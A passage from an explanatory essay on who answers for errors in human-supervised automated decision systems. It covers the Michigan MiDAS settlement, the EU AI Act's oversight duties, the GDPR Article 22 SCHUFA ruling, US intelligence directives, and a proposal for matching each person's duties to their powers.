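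The accused had paid penalties and lost wages before the state compensated them. The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under its constitution, and the state settled that autumn for $20 million. People had waited nearly nine years for the settlement, the Ford School notes. The state also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract, almost four times the settlement, to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported.

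So an institution finally paid, as it should under the third position. But the settlement ended the claim without a court deciding who was at fault, and it left open which official should have stopped the system. The case fits Elish's account poorly because the fully automated cases had no operator to take the blame. The accused workers bore the consequences of the system's errors instead.

### What the EU AI Act requires

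*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

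The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They have to:

- give the task of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support it requires;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and regulators if they have reason to think it may present a serious risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
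- tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

Both articles place the duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer. This follows the organisational view and gives the analyst some protection. If the deployer allowed two minutes for a 20-minute check, the analyst can argue that the "necessary support" was missing.

However, neither article specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart proves oversight. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs for triage. If the front company came to light a year later, the record of the analyst's mark could already have been lawfully deleted.

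These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

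The rules cover a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, so a filter installed today and left unchanged might never be covered. A system like MiDAS would probably count as high-risk if it were used in Europe, but software that only triages security alerts probably would not.

The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company, as the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. The Act therefore does not apply to the customs filter if only an intelligence agency uses it, but if customs officers also use it for ordinary smuggling cases, the exemption may no longer cover that use. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, expects legal uncertainty because national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

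### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

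An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

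The court rejected that argument for three reasons. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score affected the woman significantly. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision.

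The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, and the bank generally didn't know how the score worked. Treating the score as the decision places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which does know. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national statute authorised the scoring, and did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law.

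For a triage loop, the ruling means that how people use a score matters more than who signs the decision. But it sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and the result rested on a finding of fact about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation whose analysts confirm 98% of a reasoner's fraud flags would therefore need test results showing that the analysts don't simply approve whatever is flagged. The ruling also concerned a score that one company sold to another, so its application is less certain when the reasoner and the analyst belong to the same organisation.

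There is a good argument that Article 22 also covers some dismissals, but the SCHUFA judgment does not settle the question. If software alone cleared a woman's mammogram and she had cancer, the effect on her would be at least as serious as being refused a loan. Most discarded items aren't about a person in this way, and the GDPR doesn't apply to a filter that misses a lathe. The GDPR also doesn't cover national security, and police work falls under a separate directive.

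The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a wider package of digital reforms, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' first compromise draft no longer contained the change. EDRi is a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the change.

### US intelligence agencies

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. Directive 206 requires finished reports to cite their sources. An analyst who adopts a machine's draft is therefore still expected to show what supports it. But these standards mainly cover the evidence a report uses, and a fully sourced report can still be wrong because the filter discarded a record.

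The main recent change is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It orders defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces the previous administration's memorandum on the subject. Its accountability section prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level of command.

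This gives responsibility to the people at the top, who have the authority to change a system. But the obligations concern civil liberties, and the section does not make anyone answerable for a missed threat or a mistaken report. Another section calls for testing and requires systems to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how a system works and take corrective action, but it does not say who must act on a bad result.

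The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency with this control will find it harder to blame the supplier for failing to switch off a faulty filter.

The memorandum left much of the detail to later documents. It gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. By its own terms, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a person harmed by an agency's AI would have to rely on some other law. The civil-liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

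### Matching duties to powers

Holding someone answerable for a result they have no means to change is unfair, and it is ineffective because the failure will happen again under the next person. Anyone given a duty in the loop therefore needs the authority, information and time to carry it out.

| Who | Answers for | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How marks change later scores, and known faults | To fix or withdraw a version | Reports of failures in use | Before each release |
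| Threshold owner | The expected misses and false alarms | To move the cut-off | Measured recall and precision | Regular reviews |
| Manager | Workload | To add staff or refuse more work | How long a proper check takes | Before the queue grows |
| Analyst | Judgments on items they opened | To reject, hold or pass on an item | The underlying records | Enough for the check expected |
| Official | The action taken | To refuse or delay | Evidence on both sides, including what nobody checked | Before any harm that is hard to undo |

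When one of these is missing, the duty should move to whoever withheld it. If the analyst asks for ownership records and the manager refuses to pay for them, the manager answers for what the records would have revealed. The organisation should record such refusals next to the analyst's marks, so that an investigator finds both.

Under this rule, an analyst who had the records and the time is still responsible, which answers the objection that everyone will pass responsibility upwards and analysts will stop taking care. There is a real risk that a named threshold owner will protect themselves by lowering the cut-off until analysts are swamped, so the same person has to answer for false alarms as well as misses.

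Organisations should also decide in advance what to do about failures that are nobody's fault. Even when everyone runs it properly, a loop with 95% recall will miss one important item in 20. If that item is a patient's scan, the patient has the same illness whether or not someone was careless. When the hospital chose the threshold, it knew the loop would miss some patients' scans, so it can set money aside for those patients and tell them what happened without first finding somebody at fault.
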